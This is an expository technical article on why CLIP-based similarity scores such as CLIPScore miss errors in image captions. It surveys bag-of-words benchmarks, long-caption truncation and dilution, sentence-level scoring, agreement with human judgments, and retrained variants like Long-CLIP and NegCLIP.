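Unlike a similarity score, the probability that a text is true cannot rise when a detail is added. "The horse is brown and the fence is red" cannot be more probable than "the horse is brown", because the longer statement is true only if the shorter one is. Kargi and colleagues compare CLIP's behaviour to the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1983. People who commit this fallacy think a description is more likely when a plausible detail is added to it.

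An ideally trained CLIP model's similarity score would track how many times more often a text and an image occur together than they would by chance, not the probability that the text is true. That ratio can rise when a text gets longer.

Some invented numbers show how. Suppose the image vector captures only that a photo shows a dog in a park:

| Text | Share of all web captions | Share of captions for dogs in parks | Ratio |
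|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog" | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 50 |
| "a dog with a frisbee" | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| "a dog with a wedding cake" | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

Mentioning a frisbee doubles the ratio for every photo of a dog in a park, even if the photo has no frisbee. Mentioning a wedding cake lowers it, because wedding cakes rarely appear in such photos. If the vector also captured the absence of a frisbee, the second text would have a very low ratio, so the problem arises only to the extent that the vector captures only the gist. Real vectors surely capture more than that, but the example suggests that a similarity score is most likely to miss plausible errors. One would also expect such errors from a captioning model that has learned what usually appears in parks.

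### Training never checks a single claim

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual explanation for why the vectors, or the comparison between them, capture only the gist. The mismatched captions in a training batch belong to other images, so the gist is usually enough to rule them out.

The softmax loss from the previous section makes this concrete. Take a photo of a black dog on a red sofa in a batch of 32,768 pairs, with the scale t at its cap of 100. Suppose the photo's cosine with its own caption is 0.30, and its cosine with every other caption is 0.10. The loss for picking the right caption is then

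$$\log\left(1 + 32{,}767 \times e^{-20}\right) \approx 0.00007$$

Now suppose the model gives "a black dog on a red sofa" and "a red dog on a black sofa" the same cosine of 0.30 with the photo. The loss stays at 0.00007 unless the batch contains the second caption, which it almost never will. If it did, the loss would rise to log 2, or about 0.69, some ten thousand times higher, and training would push the two captions' embeddings apart. Without that caption, learning which colour goes with which object would barely lower the loss. Training never compares the claim "the sofa is red" by itself with the photo.

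Yuksekgonul and colleagues supported this with a retrieval experiment. They shuffled the words of every caption in two standard test sets, or cut every image into nine squares and shuffled those, and most of the models they tested lost little accuracy. Contrastive training is itself a retrieval task, so a model can reach a low training loss while ignoring word order. This means CLIP's training did little to make it learn word order, but it doesn't prove that CLIP ignores it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis, but CLIP did get better at word order, as the explanation predicts, after they trained it further with shuffled captions as extra mismatches.

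Training batches also lack half-truths. A batch contains an image's full caption and the captions of other images, but not the full caption with one wrong detail added. Kargi and colleagues describe this as strong supervision on whole sentences and weak supervision on their parts.

The argument should carry over to SigLIP because, although its sigmoid loss is computed separately for each image-text pair, the mismatched texts still come from other images in the batch. This is an inference, since Kargi and colleagues tested CLIP and its variants but not SigLIP.

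### Bags of words

If matching a caption to an image takes only the gist, the set of words in the caption is often enough, whatever their order. Researchers call a model that ignores word order a bag of words. Much of the evidence that CLIP is nearly one comes from studies done in 2022 and 2023. The models they tested are now old, but they include ViT-B/32, which the standard CLIPScore still uses.

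Yuksekgonul and colleagues made the largest of these tests, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), from photographs in which people had labelled objects, attributes and relations. Each of the 23,937 relation cases shows part of a photo with two texts, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", and the model has to give the true one the higher score. In the 28,748 attribution cases, the false text swaps two attributes, so a crouched cat and an open door become an open cat and a crouched door. CLIP got 63% on relations and 62% on attributes, where guessing gets 50%. On spatial relations such as "behind", it got only 56%.

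Calling CLIP a "bag of words" model is a slight exaggeration, because it has some sensitivity to word order. The order part of ARO offers a caption in its correct order and four scrambled versions, so guessing gets 20%. CLIP picked the correct order for 46% of COCO captions and 59% of captions from Flickr30k, another photo collection. That is not nearly enough sensitivity to tell reliably who is doing what to whom.

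Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, tested word order by hand. Each of their 400 examples has two images and two captions with exactly the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model earns the text score for an example if it prefers the right caption for both images. It earns the image score if it prefers the right image for both captions. The group score requires both. Suppose a model produces these cosines:

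| | Photo of plants around a bulb | Photo of a bulb around plants |
|---|---|---|
| "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" | 0.29 | 0.27 |

In each column, the correct caption has the higher cosine similarity, so the model passes the text score test. But the left photo has the higher similarity in both rows, so the model picks the wrong photo for the second caption and fails the image score test.

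A perfect bag-of-words model would give both captions the same vector, so it would prefer the same photo for both. Its image score would be 0%, while random scores would earn 25%. CLIP earned 10.5%, which is hard to explain unless it strongly preferred one photo regardless of the caption. Its text score was 30.75%, against 25% for random scores, and its group score was 8.0%, against 16.67%. People scored between 85% and 90% on all three. A larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, did no better overall. Lin, Pathak and colleagues report text, image and group scores of 27.8%, 11.5% and 7.8% for it in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*.

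However, Winoground measures more than word order, so some of CLIP's failures on it don't come from treating captions as bags of words. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites earlier work which found that 19.5% of the examples need complex reasoning about the image and text, and that 12.5% contain unusual or barely grammatical wording.

ARO has a different weakness. A model can solve much of it without seeing the image, because wrong captions such as "the grass is eating the horse" are implausible on their own. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two text-only models, one that rates how plausible a statement is and one that checks grammar, on ten tasks from ARO and two similar benchmarks. On nine of the ten tasks, a text-only model beat all 17 CLIP models in the comparison.

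This criticism casts more doubt on high ARO scores than on low ones. A retrained model that does well on ARO may only have learned to spot odd sentences, and Hsieh and colleagues found that the gains of such models shrank on a cleaner test. But CLIP did badly on ARO even though spotting odd sentences would have been enough to do well, so its low score still needs explaining.

Hsieh and colleagues then built a cleaner test, SugarCrepe, which has 7,512 examples of seven kinds. ChatGPT wrote wrong but sensible versions of COCO captions, and people removed those that happened to be true. The researchers then selected examples so that plausibility and grammar favoured the wrong caption as often as the right one, which lowered the two text-only models' accuracy to about 50%. The table gives the percentage of examples in which CLIP ViT-B/32 scored the right caption higher. People chose the right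 caption at least 97% of the time for every kind.

| Change to the caption | CLIP |
|---|---|
| One object replaced | 90.9 |
| One attribute replaced | 80.1 |
| Wrong object added | 77.2 |
| One relation replaced | 69.2 |
| Wrong attribute added | 68.8 |
| Two attributes exchanged | 64.0 |
| Two objects exchanged | 61.4 |

The score for replaced objects is close to the 87.2% on FOIL, which also tests replaced objects. When two attributes or objects are swapped, the caption keeps the same words, and CLIP's score falls back to near its ARO level. Nonsense sentences therefore don't explain the weakness.

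Larger models were better at detecting some kinds of error but not others. The largest model tested, with 2.5 billion parameters, scored 96.7% on replaced objects and 92.2% on added objects, but only 62.2% when two objects changed places.

The rows for additions seem to conflict with the half-truth test. On SugarCrepe, adding a wrong object lowers CLIP's score in 77.2% of cases, but on half-truths from COCO, CLIP passes only 40.2% of cases with an added entity. The likely reason is the starting text. SugarCrepe starts from a whole caption, such as "A red fire hydrant on a city sidewalk", and adds "and a trash can". The caption already names the main things in the picture, so the addition contributes nothing true. The half-truth test starts from a bare noun phrase, so almost any further phrase about the scene helps fill in the gist. Neither study varied the starting text alone, so this explanation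 is a guess, though a natural one.

Adding a wrong detail therefore does not usually raise the score. It is most likely to do so when the existing text says little and the added detail is partly true. Even when the caption was already complete, almost a quarter of wrong objects and nearly a third of wrong attributes did not lower the score.

### Is the detail missing, or lost in the comparison?

The bag-of-words tests all use the cosine, so they cannot show where the information is lost. The image vector or the text vector may not contain it, or both may contain it but the cosine does not use it.

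Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) argue for the last of these in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They used computer-generated scenes with two simple objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. CLIP's cosine similarity was higher for the right caption than for one with the colours swapped in 56% of cases, hardly better than guessing. They then tested each encoder separately with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one fact from a finished vector, here the colour of the cube. With eight colours, guessing gets 12%. The probes got 96% from image vectors and 100% from text vectors, on combinations of colour and object that were not in their training data.

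The cosine can miss what both vectors contain if they store it in different directions. Take vectors with three entries, the first for the gist. The image vector stores "the cube is the red one" as a 1 in its second entry, while the text vectors use their third entry:

- image of a red cube and a blue sphere: (4, 1, 0)
- "red cube and blue sphere": (4, 0, 1)
- "blue cube and red sphere": (4, 0, −1)

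Each vector encodes which object is red. But the image vector has a zero in the third entry, where the text vectors have 1 or −1, so both captions have a cosine of 16/17, or 0.94, with the image. If we move the third entry of each text vector into second place, the right caption gets a cosine of 1 and the wrong one gets 15/17, or 0.88.

Koishigarina and colleagues did the equivalent with real vectors. They trained a single matrix that multiplies every text vector before the comparison, without changing either encoder. Accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on scenes held back for testing. The matrix also brought the directions of the image and text probes closer together, raising the cosine between them from 0.20 to 0.75. These results make a convincing case for scenes of this type.

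In one of their control experiments, they trained new encoders to recognise which colours were present but not which object had which colour. Probes still got 66% from the image vectors and 85% from the text vectors. A probe can evidently recover a fair amount that an encoder never had to learn, so the 100% for text is weaker evidence than it looks. The gap between 66% and 96% for images is better evidence.

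The rival view is that the image encoder never captures the detail. Koishigarina and colleagues cite earlier work that found CLIP's image encoder strong on overall content and weak on finer details. CLIP's image score was zero on Winoground examples whose two photos came from one series, with the same people and a similar background. Thrush and colleagues suggested that the visual encoders might be too weak to tell such photos apart, though a failure of the cosine similarity alone could produce the same score.

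Three other results give this view some support. Koishigarina and colleagues' image probes fell from about 90% accuracy with two objects to around 60% with many, while the text probes stayed above 80%. Crowding does not destroy all the information, though. In another of their tests, image probes could still tell more than 80% of the time whether a single red sphere was hidden among up to 35 green spheres and red cubes. The matrix also helped less on photographs. It raised accuracy from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's exchanged words and only from 63% to 69% on ARO's attributes, both well below the 95% in the simple scenes.

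The third result comes from Kargi and colleagues, who retrained CLIP to prefer correct parts of captions to altered ones. If the image vector already held the necessary information, retraining only the text encoder should have worked about as well as retraining both encoders. It did for added entities, where accuracy on the half-truth test was 74.4% with only the text encoder retrained and 73.6% with both. It did not for added relations, where accuracy was 50.6% with only the text encoder retrained and 79.2% with both. This evidence is indirect, since a retrained text encoder can also learn what altered phrases tend to look like. But it suggests that the image vector holds much of the information about objects and their attributes that the standard cosine does not use, while for relations in real photographs the image vector itself has to change.

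The two views are probably right about different details. Both vectors seem to encode which of two large objects is red, but that information seems to get lost when the vectors are compared. The image vector may well not encode who stands where in a busy street. The result is the same for CLIPScore, which uses the plain cosine either way, but the difference matters to anyone hoping to fix the metric with little effort.

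### The two errors in the mural

The caption from DOCCI-Critique says the number 16 is on the side of the painted racing car, but it is on the front. The caption also mentions a checkered flag that isn't in the mural.

A similarity score will almost certainly not reveal that the number is misplaced. The image does contain a racing car with a 16 on it, so every important word in the claim has something to match. Correcting the claim would mean changing "side" to "front", which is a change of relation, and CLIP scored the caption with the right relation higher in only 69.2% of SugarCrepe cases. The 16 is also small. It is on a car in a mural behind another car, and may take up only part of one of the 49 patches CLIP's image encoder uses. The image vector probably doesn't record the 16 at all, let alone which part of the car it is on.

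The flag is the error more likely to lower the score, because it is a whole object that the image lacks, and CLIP is more sensitive to wrong objects than to any other kind of error. The score would very likely fall if the flag had replaced something real in the caption, such as the painted car. But the caption adds the flag to a description that is otherwise mostly right, and the same sentence correctly mentions blue, white and red. Checkered flags are also closely associated with motor racing, so this error is much harder to catch than an unrelated object, such as a giraffe in the mural, would be. Depending on how much the rest of the caption has already said, the flag could lower the score a little, leave it unchanged or raise it.

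Most errors in real captions are more like the 16 and flag examples than the giraffe example. In the sentences that Saito and colleagues labelled, wrong attributes were the most common type of error for many captioners. CLIP detects wrong attributes less reliably than wrong objects, even in a ten-word caption.

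## What changes when the caption is long

A paragraph-long caption from a vision-language model often exceeds a hundred words. CLIP's text encoder cuts off the end and compresses the rest into the same 512 numbers it uses for a ten-word caption. Scoring each sentence separately avoids both problems, but a sentence that begins with "it" is then scored without the noun that "it" refers to.

### Where the text stops

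CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens. Two mark the start and end of the text, which leaves 75 for the caption and CLIPScore's prefix, "A photo depicts". Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) estimate in *CLIP Is Shortsighted* that 77 tokens hold three or four sentences. The released SigLIP models accept less. The Hugging Face model card for one of them, *siglip base patch16 224*, gives a length of 64 tokens, and Tschannen and colleagues also chose 64 for SigLIP 2. In the original SigLIP experiments, Zhai and colleagues kept at most 16 tokens of each text.

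How much of a 750-character caption remains after truncation depends on how many characters a token covers. This can be estimated from ShareGPT4V, a collection of 1.2 million long captions written by models. *Long-CLIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average length of a ShareGPT4V caption as 826 characters. Lavoie and colleagues count 168.6 tokens per caption, while *SPECS* (2025), a paper on scoring long captions, counts 143. A token therefore covers about 4.9 or 5.8 characters, and a 750-character caption has roughly 130 to 153 tokens.

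| | Tokens | Characters | Share of a 750-character caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's limit | 75 | 370 to 430 | 49% to 58% |
| SigLIP's limit | 64 | 310 to 370 | 42% to 49% |
| CLIP's effective length (see below) | 20 | 100 to 120 | 13% to 15% |

The SigLIP row is rougher than the others, since SigLIP splits text into tokens differently.

Text after the cut has no effect on the score. If the last sentence of the caption mentions a dog that isn't in the image, CLIPScore is the same as it would be without the dog. Hu and colleagues found that contradictions are most common in the middle two quarters of a long caption, and CLIP's cut falls close to the boundary between those quarters, so CLIPScore can miss many of them.

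Even before the cut, later text counts less than earlier text. Zhang and colleagues collected 200 similar pictures of city scenes and had GPT-4V write a long caption for each. They gave CLIP more and more of each caption and measured how often it matched caption and picture correctly. Accuracy rose quickly up to about 20 tokens and only slowly after that, so they estimated CLIP's effective length at no more than 20 tokens. They attribute this to the encoder learning a separate vector for each position in the text, when most training captions were too short to train the later vectors properly.

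Zhang and colleagues' own model, which they had retrained on long captions, kept improving up to the full length. The later text therefore contained useful information, even though long captions usually open with a summary, so a lack of information there doesn't explain the flat curve.

Lavoie and colleagues tested position more directly. They took the first two sentences of human-written captions from DOCCI, 46.6 tokens on average, and put one to five copies of "This is a photo." in front of them. The copies don't change the information in the caption, yet retrieval got worse for CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. The two SigLIP models lost a lot of accuracy after only one or two copies. Four copies would put an average caption over SigLIP's 64-token limit, so the results for one or two are better evidence about position. Swapping the two sentences also lowered accuracy for every model, with the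 largest drop, 8.5 percentage points, for SigLIP 2. For the SigLIP models, the swap cancelled out what the second sentence had contributed.

Part of this comes from the content of the opening sentence. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) tested Zhang and colleagues' retrained model by dividing long captions into six segments and rearranging them. The original first segment gave the best retrieval even against other segments placed in the same position. A summary is the most useful sentence for finding a picture, wherever it appears in the caption. It is also where Saito and colleagues found the fewest errors, so the encoders respond most strongly to the part of a caption that least needs checking.

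### One false clause among twenty

Even when the whole caption fits within the limit, a single error may barely change the score. The following toy model shows why, though it leaves out most of what a real encoder does.

Represent each clause, meaning one claim such as "the fence is white", by a vector of length 1, and let the vectors of different clauses be at right angles to each other. The vector for a caption is the sum of its clauses, rescaled to length 1. If n true clauses describe everything in the image, the image vector is the rescaled sum of those n clauses. A caption that states all of them has a cosine of 1 with the image. Now replace one true clause with a false one that has nothing in common with the image. The two sums still share n − 1 clauses, and each has length √n, so

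$$\cos = \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{n}} = \frac{n-1}{n}$$

One wrong clause lowers the score by a quarter, to 0.75, in a caption of four clauses, but only by a twentieth, to 0.95, in a caption of twenty. On CLIP's actual scale, where a good caption might get a cosine of 0.30, a twentieth would be a drop of 0.015.

In this model, a similarity score also mixes accuracy with coverage. A caption that states only k of the n true clauses, and nothing false, has a cosine of √(k/n). Leaving out two clauses of twenty gives √(18/20), or 0.949, almost the same as the 0.95 for getting one wrong. A caption with fifteen true clauses and five false ones scores 15/20, or 0.75, which is higher than the 0.71 for a caption with ten true clauses and no errors.

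In this version a false clause added to a caption always lowers the score a little, because it has a cosine of zero with the image. Plausible errors usually have more in common with the picture than that. To see when adding one raises the score, take a caption of k clauses whose cosine with the image is c, and add a clause whose own cosine with the image is a. The sum of the first k clauses has length √k, so its product with the image vector is c√k. The new clause adds a to this product and increases the length of the sum to √(k+1). The new cosine is

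$$c' = \frac{c\sqrt{k} + a}{\sqrt{k+1}}$$

This is higher than c whenever

$$a > c\left(\sqrt{k+1}-\sqrt{k}\right)$$

The table below gives the thresholds for c = 0.25. Its last column is the average cosine of the clauses already in the caption, c/√k.

| Clauses in the caption (k) | A new clause raises the score if its cosine exceeds | Average clause already there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.104 | 0.250 |
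| 4 | 0.059 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 0.028 | 0.056 |

A clause can meet this condition even if it is false. In a long caption, it only has to fit the image about half as well as the average clause before it. A false clause with a cosine of 0.04 would raise the score of the twenty-clause caption from 0.250 to 0.253.

How far this carries over to CLIP depends mostly on the assumption that clause embeddings are at right angles, which is unrealistic. Texts usually have high cosines with each other, and two clauses about the same scene should be especially close. Suppose that every pair of clauses has a cosine of 0.5. For k = 20, the same calculation then gives a threshold of 0.177, while the average clause has a cosine of 0.181 with the image. A new clause would have to match the image almost as well as the others to raise the score, so many false clauses would lower it, but only slightly. One with an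 image cosine of 0.15 would take the score from 0.250 to 0.248. The toy model is therefore a poor guide to whether an added error raises or lowers the score of a long caption, but the change is small under both assumptions.

Real encoders also don't give every clause equal weight. Their layers combine the words with each other, and the experiments with padding and swapped sentences show that early text counts for more. Their scores are therefore much noisier than the toy model's. *SPECS* measured this on captions that fit within CLIP's limit. It split each caption into small details and added them one at a time, using either the true next detail or a random one from another picture's caption. In the toy model, a typical true detail would always raise the score and an unrelated one would always lower it.

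| | True detail raised the score | Random detail lowered the score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.6% | 68.3% |
| SigLIP | 58.6% | 76.3% |

Guessing would give about 50% in each column. SigLIP's score falls more often than CLIP's when a random detail is added, but rises less often when a true one is added. This suggests that SigLIP's score tends to fall as a caption gets longer, whether or not the added detail is true. The random details were also easy errors, since a detail from an unrelated picture is more like a giraffe in the mural than like a checkered flag. Even so, almost a third of them did not lower CLIP's score.

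### Scoring each sentence on its own

One remedy is to split the caption into sentences and compute a similarity score for each. Every sentence fits within the limit, and any error is encoded with only a few other claims. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, built a metric of this kind. They found that a fully detailed caption could get a lower CLIP score than a shorter version of itself, and attributed this to the image encoder leaving out the background. Their metric compares each sentence with both the whole image and crops of it. They also included the full caption as a separate item, which keeps some of the context but also the problems of length.

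Sentences in a paragraph depend on each other, so they can be unclear when read alone. Suppose a caption reads: "A car is parked in front of a large mural. It shows a red racing car. The number 16 is on its side." The third sentence is about the painted car, but on its own, "its side" could mean the side of the parked car, a bus or a building. Similarly, "it" in the second sentence could be a poster or a television. Even "the mural" in place of "it" would be ambiguous if the picture contains two murals.

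Splitting a caption into sentences can therefore change whether a statement is true. If a photo shows two men and only the one on the left has a blue hat, "He is wearing a blue hat" is false when the caption was describing the man on the right. Splitting removes the earlier sentence that identifies "he", so the statement seems true by itself and nothing in it would lower a similarity score.

Researchers have tried to put the context back. *Painting with Words* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite each sentence as the smallest statements that make sense alone, such as "The cat is white" and "The cat is next to a lamp". *PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to work out which words refer to the same thing, then looks for a description that picks out one object, such as "woman in white". On ten descriptions that the researchers annotated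 by hand, the program traced things back to their first mention correctly 92.5% of the time. The remaining mistakes could be serious, because every later claim about the same person would be attached to someone else. A description like "woman in white" is also unreliable if "white" is itself an error.

*SPECS* splits captions more cautiously. Its program keeps an opening phrase that begins with "The" attached to the rest of its sentence, because the phrase probably repeats something already mentioned. The program misses some possible splits in order to avoid fragments without context, which would add noise to the scores.

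Even with better splitting, a true sentence about a small object, such as a cup in the corner, may get a low score because the object contributes so little to the image vector. This is more of a problem late in a caption. When Feng and colleagues matched the objects that models mentioned in captions of 500 photos to human annotations of where each object was, they found that the objects got steadily smaller as the captions went on. Cropping the image helps, but someone has to supply the crops, and Feng and colleagues used ones that people had already drawn.

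Combining the sentence scores into one number is also awkward. Averaging them dilutes errors again, because if one sentence in ten is false, the drop in its score can lower the average by only a tenth as much. Using the lowest score avoids this, but that score will often belong to the sentence about the cup.

### Agreement with people on whole captions

Three recent studies have compared CLIPScore with human judgments of long captions. They used different pictures and asked people for different things.

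Ye and colleagues had annotators rate 500 captions for their benchmark DeCapBench, five for each of 100 pictures according to *SPECS*, which reused the ratings. (The published paper gives the number of annotators as "X", evidently a placeholder.) Kendall's τ with the human ratings was 0.27 for BLEU-4 and only 0.17 for CLIPScore. *SPECS* calls these sample-level correlations, but Ye and colleagues list a separate "sample-wise" τ with a wider gap, 0.29 to 0.15. BLEU-4 had the advantage of comparing each caption with a detailed human one. Still, it only counts shared word sequences, and on short captions CLIPScore had beaten metrics far better than BLEU-4.

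For *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) collected 6,522 votes comparing pairs of captions, written by 14 models and by people, for photos from DOCCI. The voters, mostly graduate students, took 142 seconds per vote on average. Cheng and colleagues asked them to weigh how precise and how informative each caption was, to penalise invented objects strictly, and to prefer the shorter of two similar captions if the other was noticeably too long. They then measured how often each metric's result matched the vote. Since the result could be a win for either caption or a tie, guessing would match less than half the time. They also ranked the captioners by each metric's results and compared that ranking with the one from the votes.

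The study by Ananthram and colleagues is the most useful for errors because its judges rated them separately. The dataset, DOCENT, contains four models' descriptions of 100 artworks from the US National Gallery of Art. Art history students made 600 pairwise comparisons of the descriptions, judging mistakes, omissions and overall quality, with an expert's description for reference. The students agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's α (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.51 for mistakes and 0.41 for omissions.

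| Metric | DeCapBench ratings (τ) | CapArena votes (agreement) | CapArena ranking of captioners (ρ) | DOCENT mistakes (ρ) | DOCENT omissions (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.17 | 0.33 | −0.57 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.42 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.79 | −0.10 | 0.26 |
| SPICE | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Length (longer is better) | not tested | 0.59 | 0.71 | −0.27 | 0.00 |

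CLIPScore did very poorly on CapArena. It agreed with the human votes 33% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 68% of the time. On pairs that matched a strong captioner against a weak one, which should have been the easiest, it agreed with the votes only 27% of the time. The correlation of −0.57 means that it tended to rank the captioners backwards.

The likely reason is that the better captioners wrote more. Always choosing the longer caption would have matched 59% of the votes, and CLIP cuts off or dilutes much of the extra detail. Zhang and colleagues' model, which accepts longer texts, did less badly, with 40% agreement and a ranking correlation of −0.23. So truncation may be part of the explanation, though their model was also trained differently. On DeCapBench, the same model raised Kendall's τ only from 0.172 to 0.177.

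People may prefer a caption for reasons other than its accuracy. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a model described the figure in a mural as a woman, and GPT-4o described it as possibly a deity or spiritual figure. Both descriptions were acceptable, and GPT-4o won because its description was more informative. A metric that couldn't detect any errors might still predict such votes well by rewarding detail, and the result for caption length alone shows how well this can work. CLIPScore's poor results on CapArena also don't prove that it misses errors, because it could have disagreed with the votes by undervaluing detail.

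DOCENT has separate judgments of mistakes, and CLIPScore's correlation with them is low, at 0.15. BLEU-4 and METEOR, which beat CLIPScore on the other two benchmarks, are slightly below zero, so their advantage there probably had little to do with catching errors. Longer captions usually won on CapArena, but on DOCENT they tended to have more mistakes. Always preferring the shorter description would give a correlation of 0.27 for mistakes, nearly twice CLIPScore's, and SPICE reached 0.31.

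DOCENT consists of paintings, sketches and sculptures, and CLIP may do better on photographs. But the result agrees with the other evidence about length. *SPECS* grouped captions by token count and found that CLIPScore matched human ratings reasonably well below 60 tokens and worse above that. Some of that difference may come from the data, since the comparison combined a collection of short captions with one of long captions. *SPECS* recommends ordinary CLIP for the short captions.

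### CLIPScore as evidence of fidelity

Some work on detailed captions has nevertheless used CLIPScore as evidence that a method reduces errors. In *Visual Fact Checker*, Ge, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built a system in which a language model merges two captioners' descriptions of a picture. An object detector then looks for each object in the merged caption, and the language model removes those the detector didn't find. On 5,000 COCO photos, the average CLIPScore (here, a cosine multiplied by 100) was 32.41 without the fact-checking step and 32.90 with it. Ge and colleagues took this increase as a sign of the step's importance.

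The increase is consistent with the step removing objects that weren't in the image, since CLIP detects wrong objects better than other kinds of error. But the final step also rewrites the caption. If the new version is shorter, more of it fits within CLIP's 77-token limit, and the score could rise without any gain in accuracy. The increase also isn't evidence of fewer wrong colours or positions, because the language model was instructed to change only the objects.

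The same experiment shows why these scores should not be read as measures of accuracy. Human-written captions for the photos scored 30.36, below the 32.08 of LLaVA-1.5, whose captions Ge and colleagues criticise for inventing people in the background. Human COCO captions are short and leave out a lot, but they rarely invent people. The additional detail in LLaVA-1.5's captions evidently raised the score more than the errors lowered it.

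Ge and colleagues acknowledge that CLIPScore may not be sensitive enough to detect hallucination, and they added other tests. In one, an image generator makes a new picture from the caption, and CLIP compares it with the original. They also collected 1,500 human judgments on 100 photos, and these judgments favoured their system. However, the judges weighed correctness, detail and fluency together, and they compared the system's finished captions with those from other sources. Ge and colleagues used only CLIPScore to compare captions produced with and without the fact-checking step.

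## Retrained similarity models and what they fix

Most attempts to repair CLIPScore train its encoders further, on longer captions or on captions with deliberate mistakes, and still compare the image and caption vectors by cosine similarity. The new score takes about as much computation as the old one, but it tends to improve mainly on the kinds of error included in the training.

### Longer input

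Zhang and colleagues extended CLIP's limit from 77 tokens to 248 in a model called Long-CLIP. They kept the first 20 of CLIP's position vectors, which ordinary captions had trained well, and stretched the other 57 by a factor of four, filling each new position with a blend of the two nearest old vectors. This gives 20 + 57 × 4 = 248 positions. They then retrained the model on a million long captions, which took 15 minutes on eight GPUs.

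Each training image also had a short summary caption. Zhang and colleagues trained the model to match the long caption to the full image vector and the summary to a simplified version, which kept only the 32 directions in which the batch's image vectors varied most. They wanted the model to learn details while still capturing which parts of a picture matter most.

On their 200 similar city scenes, the base-size model found the right picture for a caption 79.0% of the time, compared with 46.0% for CLIP. Most of this gain came from training on long captions. When Zhang and colleagues stretched all positions equally and left out the summaries, the model still reached 78.0%, but its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.4% to 55.1%, while Long-CLIP's fell only to 66.8%.

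A model can find a picture in this way without noticing a false detail. A hundred-word description of a street contains dozens of clues, and a model that picks up half of them will usually find the right picture. The mismatched captions in Long-CLIP's training also still belonged to other images, so the training didn't teach it to lower the score for a single wrong clause. When *SPECS* added a random detail from another picture to a correct caption, Long-CLIP's score fell in 69.9% of cases, hardly more often than CLIP's (68.3%). Those captions all fitted within CLIP's length limit, so Long-CLIP's higher limit could not help.

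Long-CLIP still relies heavily on the opening summary. Lavoie and colleagues found that swapping the first and fourth sentences of DOCCI captions lowered its retrieval score by 9.7%, and removing the first sentence lowered it by 17.1%. For their own model, DeBias-CLIP, they drop the summary from the training captions, sample from the remaining sentences and add padding so that later positions get more training. This should make later sentences count for more, whether they are true or false.

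### Edited captions as extra mismatches

Yuksekgonul and colleagues supplied the nearly right captions that ordinary training batches lack. For every caption, they gave their model NegCLIP a copy with some words swapped, such as "a red dog on a black sofa" for "a black dog on a red sofa". Kargi and colleagues write the loss for matching image i to its caption as

$$-\log\frac{e^{t s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{t s_{ij}}+\sum_{j} e^{t \tilde{s}_{ij}}}$$

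Here s_ij is the cosine between image i and caption j, and s̃_ij is the cosine between image i and the swapped copy of caption j. The swapped copy is now always in the batch, so the loss stays at log 2 or more, as in the earlier example, until training gives the two captions different cosines.

NegCLIP handled swapped words better than CLIP. According to *SPECS*, NegCLIP picked the right caption in 81.1% of ARO's attribute cases and 70.5% of its relation cases, compared with 64.0% and 59.8% for CLIP. On half-truths from COCO, NegCLIP's accuracy was 53.8%, up from CLIP's 34.0%.

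Only part of that second gain comes from the swapped captions. Kargi and colleagues also trained CLIP on the same COCO captions without the swaps, which raised accuracy on added entities from 40.2% to 62.6%. NegCLIP did no better, at 62.2%. The swaps helped only with added relations, raising accuracy from 25.1% to 45.5%. This makes sense, because a swap reuses the caption's words and so never mentions an object that the picture lacks.

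*TripletCLIP* (Patel, Kusumba and colleagues, 2024) made the edits more natural and added pictures. A language model rewrites each caption with a few changes, and an image generator draws the rewritten version. The two-part loss trains the model to match the original image more closely to the original caption than to the edited one, and the generated image more closely to the edited caption than to the original. With NegCLIP, a swapped caption is always wrong, so a model can lower the loss partly by learning what swapped captions look like. That shortcut is less useful in TripletCLIP because each caption is right for one picture and wrong for the other, though generated pictures may have a recognisable look too.

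Most of the improvement came from the edited captions. On SugarCrepe, the benchmark with sensible but wrong captions, a model trained without edited captions or generated images scored 54.1%. Edited captions alone raised this to 61.7%, generated images alone to 56.3%, and both together to 63.5%. These scores are still below the original CLIP's average of about 73% over SugarCrepe's seven kinds of error. Patel and colleagues trained their models from scratch on a few million web images, while CLIP had 400 million, so their experiment shows that the method helps given equal training resources, but not that TripletCLIP is a better metric than CLIP.

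Testing whether a model detects invented objects requires a different kind of caption edit. *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) introduces OHD-Caps, a test in which a model has to pick the one correct caption out of 28. In 21 of the wrong captions, GPT-4 inserted one to three objects that aren't in the picture, and in the other six it removed or altered something. Guessing would succeed 3.6% of the time. CLIP ViT-B/32 got 14.3%, NegCLIP 28.6% and the base-size SigLIP 30.1%.

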